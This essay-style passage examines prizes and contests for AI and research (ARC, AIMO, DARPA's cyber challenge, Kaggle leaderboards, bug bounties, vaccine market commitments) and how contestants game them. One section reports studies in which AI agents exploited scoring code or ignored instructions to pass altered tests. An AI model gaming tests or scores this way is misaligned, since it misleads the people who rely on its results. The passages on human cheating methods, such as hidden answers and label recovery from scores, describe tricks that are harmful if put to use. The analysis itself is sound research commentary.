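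The Netflix contest put customers' privacy at risk. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed they could identify some people in the anonymous data by matching it with public film reviews. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010, after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission. The first contest also helped make matrix factorization a standard method for recommender systems, because so many people had learned it on Netflix's data.

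### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next large AI contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, put more emphasis on practical use. From 2023 to 2025, teams built systems to find and fix security flaws in software without human help. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. A system had to find a flaw, prove it existed with an input that triggered it, and write a patch that removed it without breaking the program. A working patch earned more points than finding the flaw.

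Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, after winning $2 million each in the semi-final. Their systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These are the best evidence that the score measured something useful, because planted flaws may be easier or odder than natural ones. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million.

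The finalists had to release their systems as open source. Four did so when DARPA announced the results, and the others were to follow. DARPA and a sister agency for health research also set aside $1.4 million to help bring the tools into the software that critical infrastructure depends on. Netflix's prize had no similar step for adoption, although Netflix could do that work itself. Maintainers of open-source software, by contrast, are often volunteers, and they still need time to read patches that pass automatic tests.

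Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the contestants access to their language models, and the contestants built the systems around those models.

### The ARC Prize

The researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series of puzzles to test whether a system can learn a new rule from a few examples. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* allows two guesses per grid and counts a guess only if it matches exactly. A study in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found that people could solve all the tasks without training. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small video games with no stated rules or goals.

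Entries to ARC Prize run on limited hardware on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. They have no internet access, which rules out models like GPT and Claude that run only on their owners' servers. The 2026 rules require contestants to publish their own code for anyone to use before they receive an official score on the private test.

In 2025 the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of about $0.20 a puzzle. The winning team, two NVIDIA researchers, fine-tuned a model with only 4 billion parameters, which did better on the puzzles than far larger models. This suggests that a high score at the time reflected practice at this kind of puzzle more than general ability.

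A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The number of teams across the two contests rose to 8,466, and the organizers received 708 papers, up from 90 the year before. AI tools that write code and papers probably explain some of that growth.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Frieder compressed the model to fit the permitted hardware by removing some parts and storing others at three bits per number. For the grid puzzles, several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. For the games, an agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out.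 On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 with four modest GPUs in twelve hours, and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 with one GPU in nine hours. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

The table compares the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-3 with the labs' models, using Faisal's figures. ARC Prize tests the labs' models separately, with the same setup for every company. In some cases it also tests them with an adapter from the model's provider that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

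| System | Standard setup | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Tufa Labs (contest winner) | 72.56%, using its own software | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Contestants write all the software around their model, so the adapter column is arguably the fairer comparison, and there the labs are well ahead. They also spend far more. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, cost $26,000 to score 62.7% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If a GPU like Frieder's rents for $5 an hour, nine hours cost $45. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different hidden games, but the costs differ by several hundred times, so even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion.

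Solved grid puzzles have little use in themselves, so the prize's value depends on whether the methods work elsewhere. Compressing a large model to run on one GPU surely works elsewhere, and so does having agents keep searchable notes. It is harder to know how much the prize added, because the underlying open models improved a great deal in the same year and contestants didn't make most of them. One entry avoids this problem because it was trained from scratch. It has only 76 million parameters and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winner.

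### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The trading firm XTX Markets funds the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. The prize offers $5 million to the first AI model that performs at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in a competition the organizers approve. Smaller progress prizes go to the best entries in Kaggle contests, where a system must solve 50 problems with limited hardware. To be eligible, teams must publish their code, methods, data and model parameters, according to AIMO Prize.

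The winning score was 29 out of 50 in 2024 and 34 in 2025, though the two contests used different problems. The 2024 winner, Team Numina, tried each problem 48 times and took the most common answer. NVIDIA's team won in 2025 after training on 540,000 problems and teaching its model to pick the best of several solutions. More than 4,000 teams entered the third contest, and the top leaderboard score reached 46. A score of 47 would have unlocked a further $1,589,248, based on the figures in Lean Zulip's *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025).

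*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry to that third contest. The system ran on one GPU for five hours and used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with no extra training. It attempted each problem eight times and chose an answer by vote. Voting helps less when the attempts make the same mistakes. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, *N* attempts are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at ρ = 0.3 eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6. Nitarach therefore assigned the attempts different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards.

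This didn't help, because the correlation was already at or below zero and the new strategies were individually worse. None of more than 23 experiments reliably beat the plain version, which averaged 39.3 points. Switching to a smaller model from the same family lowered the score by about 8 points, four times the effect of any change to the instructions. Identical runs also scored anywhere from 34 to 42, so Nitarach recommends submitting the same system repeatedly in the hope of a lucky score.

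If that result holds for other entries, much of the progress in AIMO scores comes from companies that release open models but don't compete. The labs' best closed models were even further ahead. Nitarach cites a March 2025 test in which commercial models, given enough computing power, solved all 50 problems, while the best contest entry solved 34 of them.

AIMO scores the final answer, which a computer can mark. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) argue that a right answer doesn't show that the model reasoned soundly. They turn olympiad problems into templates, so that they can change details such as a triangle's side lengths and compute the new answer automatically. Some of these variants systematically mislead models that solved the original, including GPT-5.2. In their contest, entrants look inside a model that solved a problem to predict whether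 it will still answer correctly after such changes. AIMO's organizers have also started a contest in which experts grade full proofs and contestants may use only fully open models. Expert grading is slow and expensive, but graders can mark down a correct answer that was a lucky guess.

The duty to publish is probably AIMO's most valuable condition, since it gives other researchers the winner's data as well as its answers. Other incentives can also lead to publication. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model, and releases the trained models, data, code and a record of the computing used. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, so it has a reason to publish with or without a prize.

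### Did the money move the large labs?

Prize money did reach independent researchers. Chen won roughly $450,000 across the ARC contests, which could pay for several years of one person's work. But most of these sums are too small to matter much to the large labs. At its revenue rate of late November 2026, OpenAI takes in $5 million, the whole AIMO grand prize, in less than an hour. To qualify for a progress prize, it would also have to publish its model's parameters, which for a leading model are worth far more than the prize.

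In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both reached AIMO's goal of a gold-medal score at the IMO. Their general-purpose reasoning models each solved five of the six problems, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). Neither company published its model.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled when its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did badly on the benchmark. It traced much of the problem to a test setup that discarded the model's reasoning between moves. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI highlighted its score of 99.9% with an adapter, while ARC Prize also recorded 62.7% in its standard setup, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. OpenAI could not have won any of the ARC money with GPT-6 Astra, but it still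 cared about the benchmark because customers, investors and rivals look at the scores.

The Millennium Prizes are a cleaner test because they have no hardware limits. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours, and the computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). OpenAI said it would not seek the prize and wanted recognition for its models' success. Since it spent at least ten times the prize and did not seek it, the money was not its motive.

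On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with Anthropic's Claude in about six weeks. Here too the $1 million prize had done little to attract people. Before the proof, Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* had described how few mathematicians were working on the problem, although the prize had been on offer for decades.

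The prize list may still have influenced which problems the labs attempted. Newspaper readers can understand the phrase "one of the Millennium Problems", so a company that wants to show what its model can do has good reason to pick from the list. This matches Moser and Nicholas's conclusion that publicity explains much of what prizes do. The effect was probably small for the Riemann hypothesis, since David Hilbert had already put it on his famous list of problems in 1900. It may have been larger for Navier–Stokes, which few people outside mathematics and engineering had heard of.

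The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, gives three purposes for the prizes, none of which is to pay mathematicians a wage: showing the public that mathematics is full of open problems, stressing the value of working on the hardest ones, and recognizing historic achievements. The institute's rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and a two-year wait before it considers an award. It defends the delay on the grounds that it looks for both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. Formal verification settles correctness within hours or days, but broad acceptance depends on people working through the proof, which the institute expects to be arduous for the Riemann hypothesis.

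That is a sensible condition, because much of a proof's value to mathematicians lies in the ideas they can reuse. But a sponsor can impose conditions only on people who want its money. ARC Prize could require Chen to publish his code. OpenAI has already turned down the Clay Institute's $1 million, so the institute can't use the prize to make OpenAI write a proof that people can follow.

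## How contestants game a prize's rules

Some contestants will look for ways to meet a prize's conditions without building what the sponsor wanted. In the four-activity example, a loophole in the test cut the highest surplus a prize could produce from 4.5 to 0.9. Real contestants have submitted entries until one scored well by luck, obtained the test answers, published only their best result, and exploited the way a contest computes its scores. Since AI began writing entries, some have also submitted more than the judges can review.

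### Luck that looks like skill

A program that guesses every answer on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. If a contestant submits 100 such programs, the luckiest will typically score about 54%, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, and the luckiest of 100 will typically score about 51.3%.

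Contestants can do much better if the organizer tells them every score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who submits random lists of answers, keeps the lists that scored at least half, and then answers each question the way most of the kept lists did. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The table gives approximate apparent scores for guessers whose true score is 50%.

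| Questions | Submissions | Luckiest single list | Majority vote of the kept lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.1% | 71.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 51.3% | 52.3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% |

On new questions the combined list would still score about 50%.

Contest organizers limit how often teams can submit. ImageNet (2015), which ran a leading contest in recognizing the contents of photographs, allowed two submissions a week on its test server. Its organizers reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48. They said the extra submissions let the team pick the best of many similar systems and choose its research directions using the test data.

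Picking the luckiest of many versions can't have lowered Baidu's error rate much, because the test set had 100,000 images. If a system's true error rate is 5%, the best of 200 independent versions would score about 4.8% by chance, and Baidu's versions were probably too similar to gain that much. But the leading teams were only a few tenths of a percentage point apart. The organizers asked the team not to take part for 12 months. According to AIwire (2015), the team apologized for what it called a mistake, and Baidu dismissed its leader, Ren Wu, who denied breaking any rules.

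### The Ladder

Kaggle, the website that hosts the ARC and AIMO contests, usually splits its test questions into two parts. A public ranking shows contestants' scores on one part during the contest, and the final ranking depends on the other. The split protects the prize money, but the public ranking can still mislead people who follow it.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism makes the public ranking harder to game by revealing less about each entry. The organizer sets a margin, say 1 point. If a new entry beats the contestant's previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If a contestant's best score is 80% and their next entry scores 80.6%, they still see 80% and can't tell whether the entry was slightly better or far worse. If it scores 81.4%, they see 81%.

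The proof that this works relies on a limit to how much a contestant can learn from the leaderboard. With a margin of 1 point, the displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, so a short code can record everything the leaderboard revealed, namely which submissions improved the score and what score appeared each time. If the code is *B* bits long, the contestant's choices can have led to at most about 2^*B* different programs. The organizer can then calculate how much luck could raise the best score among that many programs, just as with the 100 guessers.

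If contestants make *k* submissions on a test with *n* questions, the Ladder's error is at most roughly the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises that limit by about a quarter, while on an ordinary leaderboard it can multiply an attacker's gain by ten. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can push the error below roughly √(log *k*/*n*), so luck always has some effect on the scores.

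The margin by which a new entry must beat the previous best is hard to choose in advance, so "The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" offers a version that calculates it from how often one entry is right where the other is wrong. If that happens on 10% of 1,000 questions, the new entry must win by about 1 percentage point. If it happens on 10% of 10,000 questions, the margin is about 0.3 points.

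Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions, using the Ladder, a leaderboard that updates a team's score only when a new entry significantly beats its previous best. The ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's. They also compared the leader with the other nine entries in the public top ten and found that only two were distinguishable from it on the private data. The order at the top of a close contest can therefore be mostly luck, even if nobody cheats.

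The simplest version of the Ladder assumes each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A contestant with 30 accounts, like the Baidu team, would therefore force the organizer to collect 30 times as many questions. Blum and Hardt suggest tracking each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, which removes the reason to open more accounts.

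### How much of this happens?

Human contestants, at least, game a prize's rules less than theory suggests. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. If contestants had tuned their entries to the public questions, their private scores would have been clearly worse, but mostly they weren't. Even among the top entries, the possible effect was typically under 1 percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions usually had tiny test sets, or public and private questions that came from different sources. In one contest on brain recordings, the test data came from only seven people, and the organizers split it into public and private sets by person.

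*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar result for ImageNet. Models ranked in almost the same order on newly collected photographs as on the originals, although thousands of papers had used the originals.

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Kaggle's payment rule probably helps too. Prize money depends on the private questions, so contestants who tune an entry to the public ones only hurt their own chances. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that limits on reusing test data may do little good, but their evidence comes from contests that had both such limits and a private test, so it is weak evidence about a benchmark with no hidden part.

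Comparing a team's scores on the two parts of a test also can't reveal that the team stole the answers to both, because it will do equally well on each.

### Stolen answers and leaky scores

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption website, ran a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly pets would find homes. It planned to use the winning entries to help shelters write better profiles. The winning team, BestPetting, scored 0.912 out of 1 and took the $10,000 top prize. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained the test answers, probably by collecting them from a website, and hidden them in its code behind functions with dull names. The team used the real answer for only one pet in ten, to avoid a suspiciously perfect score. Without the answers, it would have scored about 0.43 and placed about 100th.

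Nobody noticed the cheating for nine months, until Benjamin Minixhofer, a teenager who had come sixth, volunteered to help build the winning entries into the website and found the hidden data while working through the code. Kaggle permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, the team member it held mainly responsible, and his employer dropped him. Pleskov said he had cared about his Kaggle ranking, not the money. The contest had a held-out test set, which was kept from contestants so that scores would reflect general ability, but it failed because the information was available elsewhere. A language model can have the same advantage without anyone intending it if its training text included the test questions.

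Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, showed that a contestant could work out the correct answers, a few at a time, from the precise scores that the contest returned. He tried it on the first stage of a cancer-screening contest and reached a perfect score without training a system to recognize anything. He came fourth out of 848, so three other contestants must also have had scores that rounded to perfect, whether or not they used the same method.

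In June 2026, contestants on Zindi (2026), another contest website, found that the order of the rows in a test file revealed information about the answers. Several asked the organizers to shuffle the rows and score everyone again. One contestant thought that anyone who used the row order would get caught anyway, because the top entrants would have to share their code at the end.

### Publishing only the best result

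Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. It offers no prize, but AI companies care about its rankings for the same reasons they care about benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few preferred companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

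In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own to the real site and found that this can bring an advantage even when the versions are identical or nearly identical.

The more a company's versions differ, the more it gains from choosing the best one. The best of ten scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. Choosing the best version before release is normal engineering, as OpenAI did with HH. The ranking becomes misleading because the public sees one score and doesn't know how many others the company discarded. New votes on the chosen version would remove the part of its lead that was luck, but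 not any skill it had at pleasing voters.

### When the contestants are AI agents

People usually game a contest only if they think of the trick, find it worth the effort and don't mind cheating. An AI agent that has learned to maximize scores may try a trick just because it works. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model tried to exploit the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its runs on a broader set. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

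Later that year Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published ImpossibleBench, which alters the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by ignoring the instructions. On one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the time. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made models worse at the ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. These results are for 2025 models, and current ones may cheat at quite different rates.

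Agents can also submit far more often than people, which gives them more chances to score well by luck. One way to judge whether an agent's result will hold up is by how long a description it needs. Arora and Zhang proposed imagining that the model is explained to a referee who knows the field but has seen no information that could have leaked from the test, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this idea to AI research agents. Short explanations can describe only a few models, so if one is enough, the result is less likely to be luck. If the explanation needs hundreds of oddly specific settings, they may have come from the test data. The Ladder's proof uses the same kind of counting.

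### Bug bounties and machine-written reports

A bug bounty is a standing prize for anyone who reports a security flaw in software. Unlike a Kaggle contest, it has no automatic scoring, so somebody has to read every entry.

A report is worth sending if the reward times the chance of earning it exceeds the cost of writing the report. When a plausible report took days of work, few people sent one unless they thought they had found something. If a language model writes it for a few cents and the smallest reward is $500, a report with a one-in-a-thousand chance is worth at least 50 cents to its sender. The cost of reviewing a report hasn't fallen nearly as much.

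This happened to curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has documented it closely. Its bug bounty began in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15% of reports used to be real, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, so the team had to read roughly three times as many reports to find each flaw. One report that year gave convincing technical evidence for an attack on a function that didn't exist in curl, as Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Stenberg asked people to declare their use of AI, but after a few reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

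| Period | Top reward | Reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and before | $10,000 | – | Over 15% |
| 2025 | $10,000 | More than double the 2024 rate | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | None | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Removing the money seems to have removed the junk, but AI tools also improved quickly in those months. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that almost every report now involved AI and that most were very good. Money can't be the whole explanation for the 2025 flood either. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, saw no similar rise, and an audience member at a talk by Stenberg described a 600% increase at a project that had never paid bounties.

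The last row of the table shows at least four times as many reports as in 2024, with about the same share confirmed, so people were finding real flaws in curl roughly four times as fast, for no reward. Once AI made the search easy, a prize for finding flaws paid for work that people were ready to do for free. The scarce work was now checking reports and fixing flaws, and the bounty had never paid curl's maintainers for most of that.

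By October the curl team was getting about ten reports a day. On October 26 it began handling all but the serious ones in public so that anyone could help assess and fix them (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). The project also cut the limit on proposed code changes a contributor could have open at once to two, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026. The November 21 update reported a calmer week, with eight reports and no confirmed flaws, though this may have been partly chance. By then curl had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and many contributors had some help from AI. The December 5 update again mentions a large number of reports, including 25 minor findings from an Anthropic scanning project, and 19 flaws awaiting publication.

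Other sponsors have had similar trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for many companies, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or of poor quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The same month, HackerOne (2026) paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source software, because bugs were being found faster than they could be fixed. The pause ended rewards at Node.js, a widely used tool for running web software, because the fund had paid for them, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

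Google tightened the rules of its open-source bounty in March. From October 1 it stopped taking reports of flaws in the products themselves, because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google's own AI agents have found hundreds of real flaws in its software (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). When Google runs the search itself, it also pays for checking the results, so it has a reason to filter them first.

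### What might help

Fresh hidden tests deal well with luck and repeated submission if they are large enough. A sponsor needs about 16,000 yes-or-no questions to keep the luckiest of 100 guessers within 1 percentage point of its true score. AIMO's contests have 50 problems. A system with an 80% chance of solving each problem would solve 40 on average, but the best of ten identical runs would solve about 44. Writing thousands of olympiad problems isn't practical, so AIMO can't easily separate entries that are close together, and a large prize for solving one more problem is awarded partly by luck.

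A sponsor can reuse a limited set of hidden data more times. The method in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) compares each result on the researcher's own data with the result on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the researcher's own figure, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they disagree, it returns the hidden figure with some random noise. This protects against overfitting, but no statistical method helps when the answers are on a public website, as PetFinder's probably were.

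Audits catch that kind of cheating if someone reads the code. Suppose a cheater wins $10,000 if undetected, and an audit catches one cheater in ten. The penalty must then be worth more than $90,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Losing a career might be that large a penalty, but losing an anonymous account isn't. Raising the chance of detection is probably easier than raising the penalty. Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make winners publish their code, as ARC Prize and AIMO now do, so that rivals with a motive to find cheating can examine it. Organizers can also watch behaviour during the contest, as ImageNet's did when they spotted Baidu's accounts.

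In a field trial, the sponsor tests an entry in its intended setting. PetFinder ran something like a field trial by accident, and it exposed cheating that the contest had missed. DARPA's desert race was close to a field trial from the start. Field trials are slow, though, and PetFinder's took months of a volunteer's spare time.

A sponsor that holds back part of the prize until the trial ends wouldn't have to recover that money from a contestant who cheated. The Internet Bug Bounty similarly paid only after a project had confirmed, fixed and published the flaw, and it gave the project 20% of the reward. Delayed payment protected the fund from paying for false reports, but reports still piled up, and the projects had to read them all to find out which were false. Delayed payment also makes honest contestants wait, which is hardest on people without savings.

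Deposits make senders pay for some of the time spent reading their reports. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen suggests about $100 per report, returned to anyone who made an honest mistake. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* sets out such a rule for a security bounty platform, with $100 as its example. If the reward is $500, the deposit is $100, and the sender of a failed report has an even chance of losing the deposit, then sending a report is profitable on average only if its chance of success is above about 9%, ignoring the time spent writing it. That would deter reports with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success but not a typical report to curl in the spring of 2026.

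It is hard to decide who should lose the deposit. Cantina keeps it for spam and deliberately exaggerated reports, which seems fair. It also keeps it for clearly machine-written reports, though Stenberg says most good reports now involve AI. He decided not to charge curl's reporters because international payments and disputes are a burden, and because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. For a student in a poor country, $100 can be more than a month's spare income.

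Smaller rewards make every kind of gaming less profitable, but they also weaken the incentive to do the real work. Google has cut individual rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser while still offering up to $250,000 for a complete attack, according to SecurityWeek. It expects to pay out more in total than the $17.1 million it paid in 2025. This is sensible when flaws become easier to find, because it saves the large rewards for results that are still hard to get. But cutting cash rewards doesn't deter contestants who want something else. Pleskov cheated for Kaggle points, and Chatbot Arena never offered any money.

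Google has also asked people whose reports of flaws it no longer accepts to try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. A sponsor can still receive hundreds of bad patches that someone has to review, but a good patch reduces the maintainers' work, while a good report of a flaw adds to it.

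## Advance market commitments for vaccines

Under an advance market commitment (AMC), a company earns very little if nobody wants its product, whereas PetFinder paid its contest winners before anyone had tried to use their programs. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect people too poor to cover a company's research costs. Donors launched the first AMC in 2009 for a vaccine against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. Pneumococcus was then killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries.

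### How the pneumococcal fund paid

Six donors pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 to the pneumococcal advance market commitment (AMC), run by Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries. Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* lists $635 million from Italy, $485 million from Britain, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia, and $50 million each from Norway and the Gates Foundation. The World Bank held the money, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, bought the doses.

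To draw on the $1.5 billion fund, a manufacturer signed a ten-year agreement to supply a set number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each. Its share of the fund equaled the share it had promised of the 200 million doses a year that Gavi expected to need. In 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of that target, which entitled each of them to $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 a dose on the first doses each company sold, so a company received $7.00 a dose at first and at most $3.50 afterwards.

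The $1.5 billion subsidizes about 429 million doses at $3.50 each, enough for 143 million children at three doses per child. Meeting the full target for ten years would take 2 billion doses, so the subsidy covered about 21% of them and averaged 75 cents a dose across all 2 billion. Gavi's ordinary budget and the countries had to cover the base price of those doses, which could come to $7 billion and would make the subsidy less than a fifth of the total cost.

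An independent committee decided whether a vaccine met the scheme's target product profile. Pneumococcus has many strains, called serotypes, and a vaccine protects mainly against the ones it contains. The profile required every vaccine to include three specific strains. Pfizer's older vaccine, which covered seven strains common in rich countries, did not qualify.

A vaccine that passed still earned nothing until a country asked for it. To get it, the 73 eligible countries had to apply and already be reaching 70% of their children with the standard vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020). They also paid part of the price, about 20 cents a dose.

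### Paying for factories or for research

Vaccine makers hesitate to build factories to supply poor countries because they fear that buyers will push the price down once the factory exists. Suppose a plant costs $400 million and will make 200 million doses, each of which then costs $1 to produce. Once the plant is built, the company is better off accepting any price above $1 than leaving it idle. If an aid agency refuses to pay more than $2, the company recovers only $200 million after production costs, and a company that expects this won't build the plant. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A binding commitment to pay $3.50 a dose, made before construction, solves it because the company then recovers $500 million.

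*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020; published in a journal in 2022) examines what the binding promise should reward. All three economists helped design the pneumococcal scheme, so they aren't neutral about it, but their argument is easy to check.

When a vaccine is close to market, the company has already done most of the research, and the shortage is of factories. A fixed fund that only adds a subsidy to each dose gives a single supplier little reason to build more capacity, because the supplier will eventually collect the whole fund however small its factory is. A bigger factory only lets it collect the money sooner. The table shows what the subsidy from the $1.5 billion fund is worth to the company today, at 5% interest.

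| Design | Capacity of 50 million doses a year | Capacity of 100 million | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fund that keeps its interest | $1,500 million | $1,500 million | Nothing |
| Fixed fund whose interest goes to the donors | $1,220 million | $1,350 million | $130 million |
| Fund shared out by promised supply | $356 million | $711 million | $355 million |

If the extra capacity costs $250 million more than it would earn at the base price, the company builds it only under the last design, which the pneumococcal scheme used. That design also saves the donors money, because the other two pay the smaller factory three or four times as much for the same doses. In the model, a contract that dictates the company's capacity can do better still.

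An advance market commitment for a vaccine that doesn't exist yet has to pay for research as well as factories, so it must be larger. But the company doesn't yet know much about its own production costs, so it has less private information to bargain with, which makes the deal somewhat cheaper for the donor. Setting money aside for a second and third supplier keeps prices down later, but it shrinks the reward for being first, and the donor wants to encourage companies to be first when there is no vaccine.

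The specification is the hardest part, because nobody can describe a good product fifteen years ahead. Kremer and colleagues see the country's own payment as a "kill switch" for products that meet the written terms but turn out to be of little use. In an example from their other paper, scientists wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria before a malaria vaccine arrives. Under an AMC, countries would stop asking for the vaccine and the donors would owe nothing, but the sponsor of a prize would still have to pay.

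### Did it work?

Supply of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine to Gavi's 73 countries grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the French edition of the final independent evaluation of the pilot advance market commitment. By 2018, nearly half the children in those countries were getting the full course. India, which has almost a third of the countries' babies, did not start until 2017, and only in five states.

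Some of this would have happened without the AMC. To estimate how much, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which Gavi supported over a similar period without an AMC. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi's countries by coverage worldwide. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world rate almost five years faster. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. At three doses per baby and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

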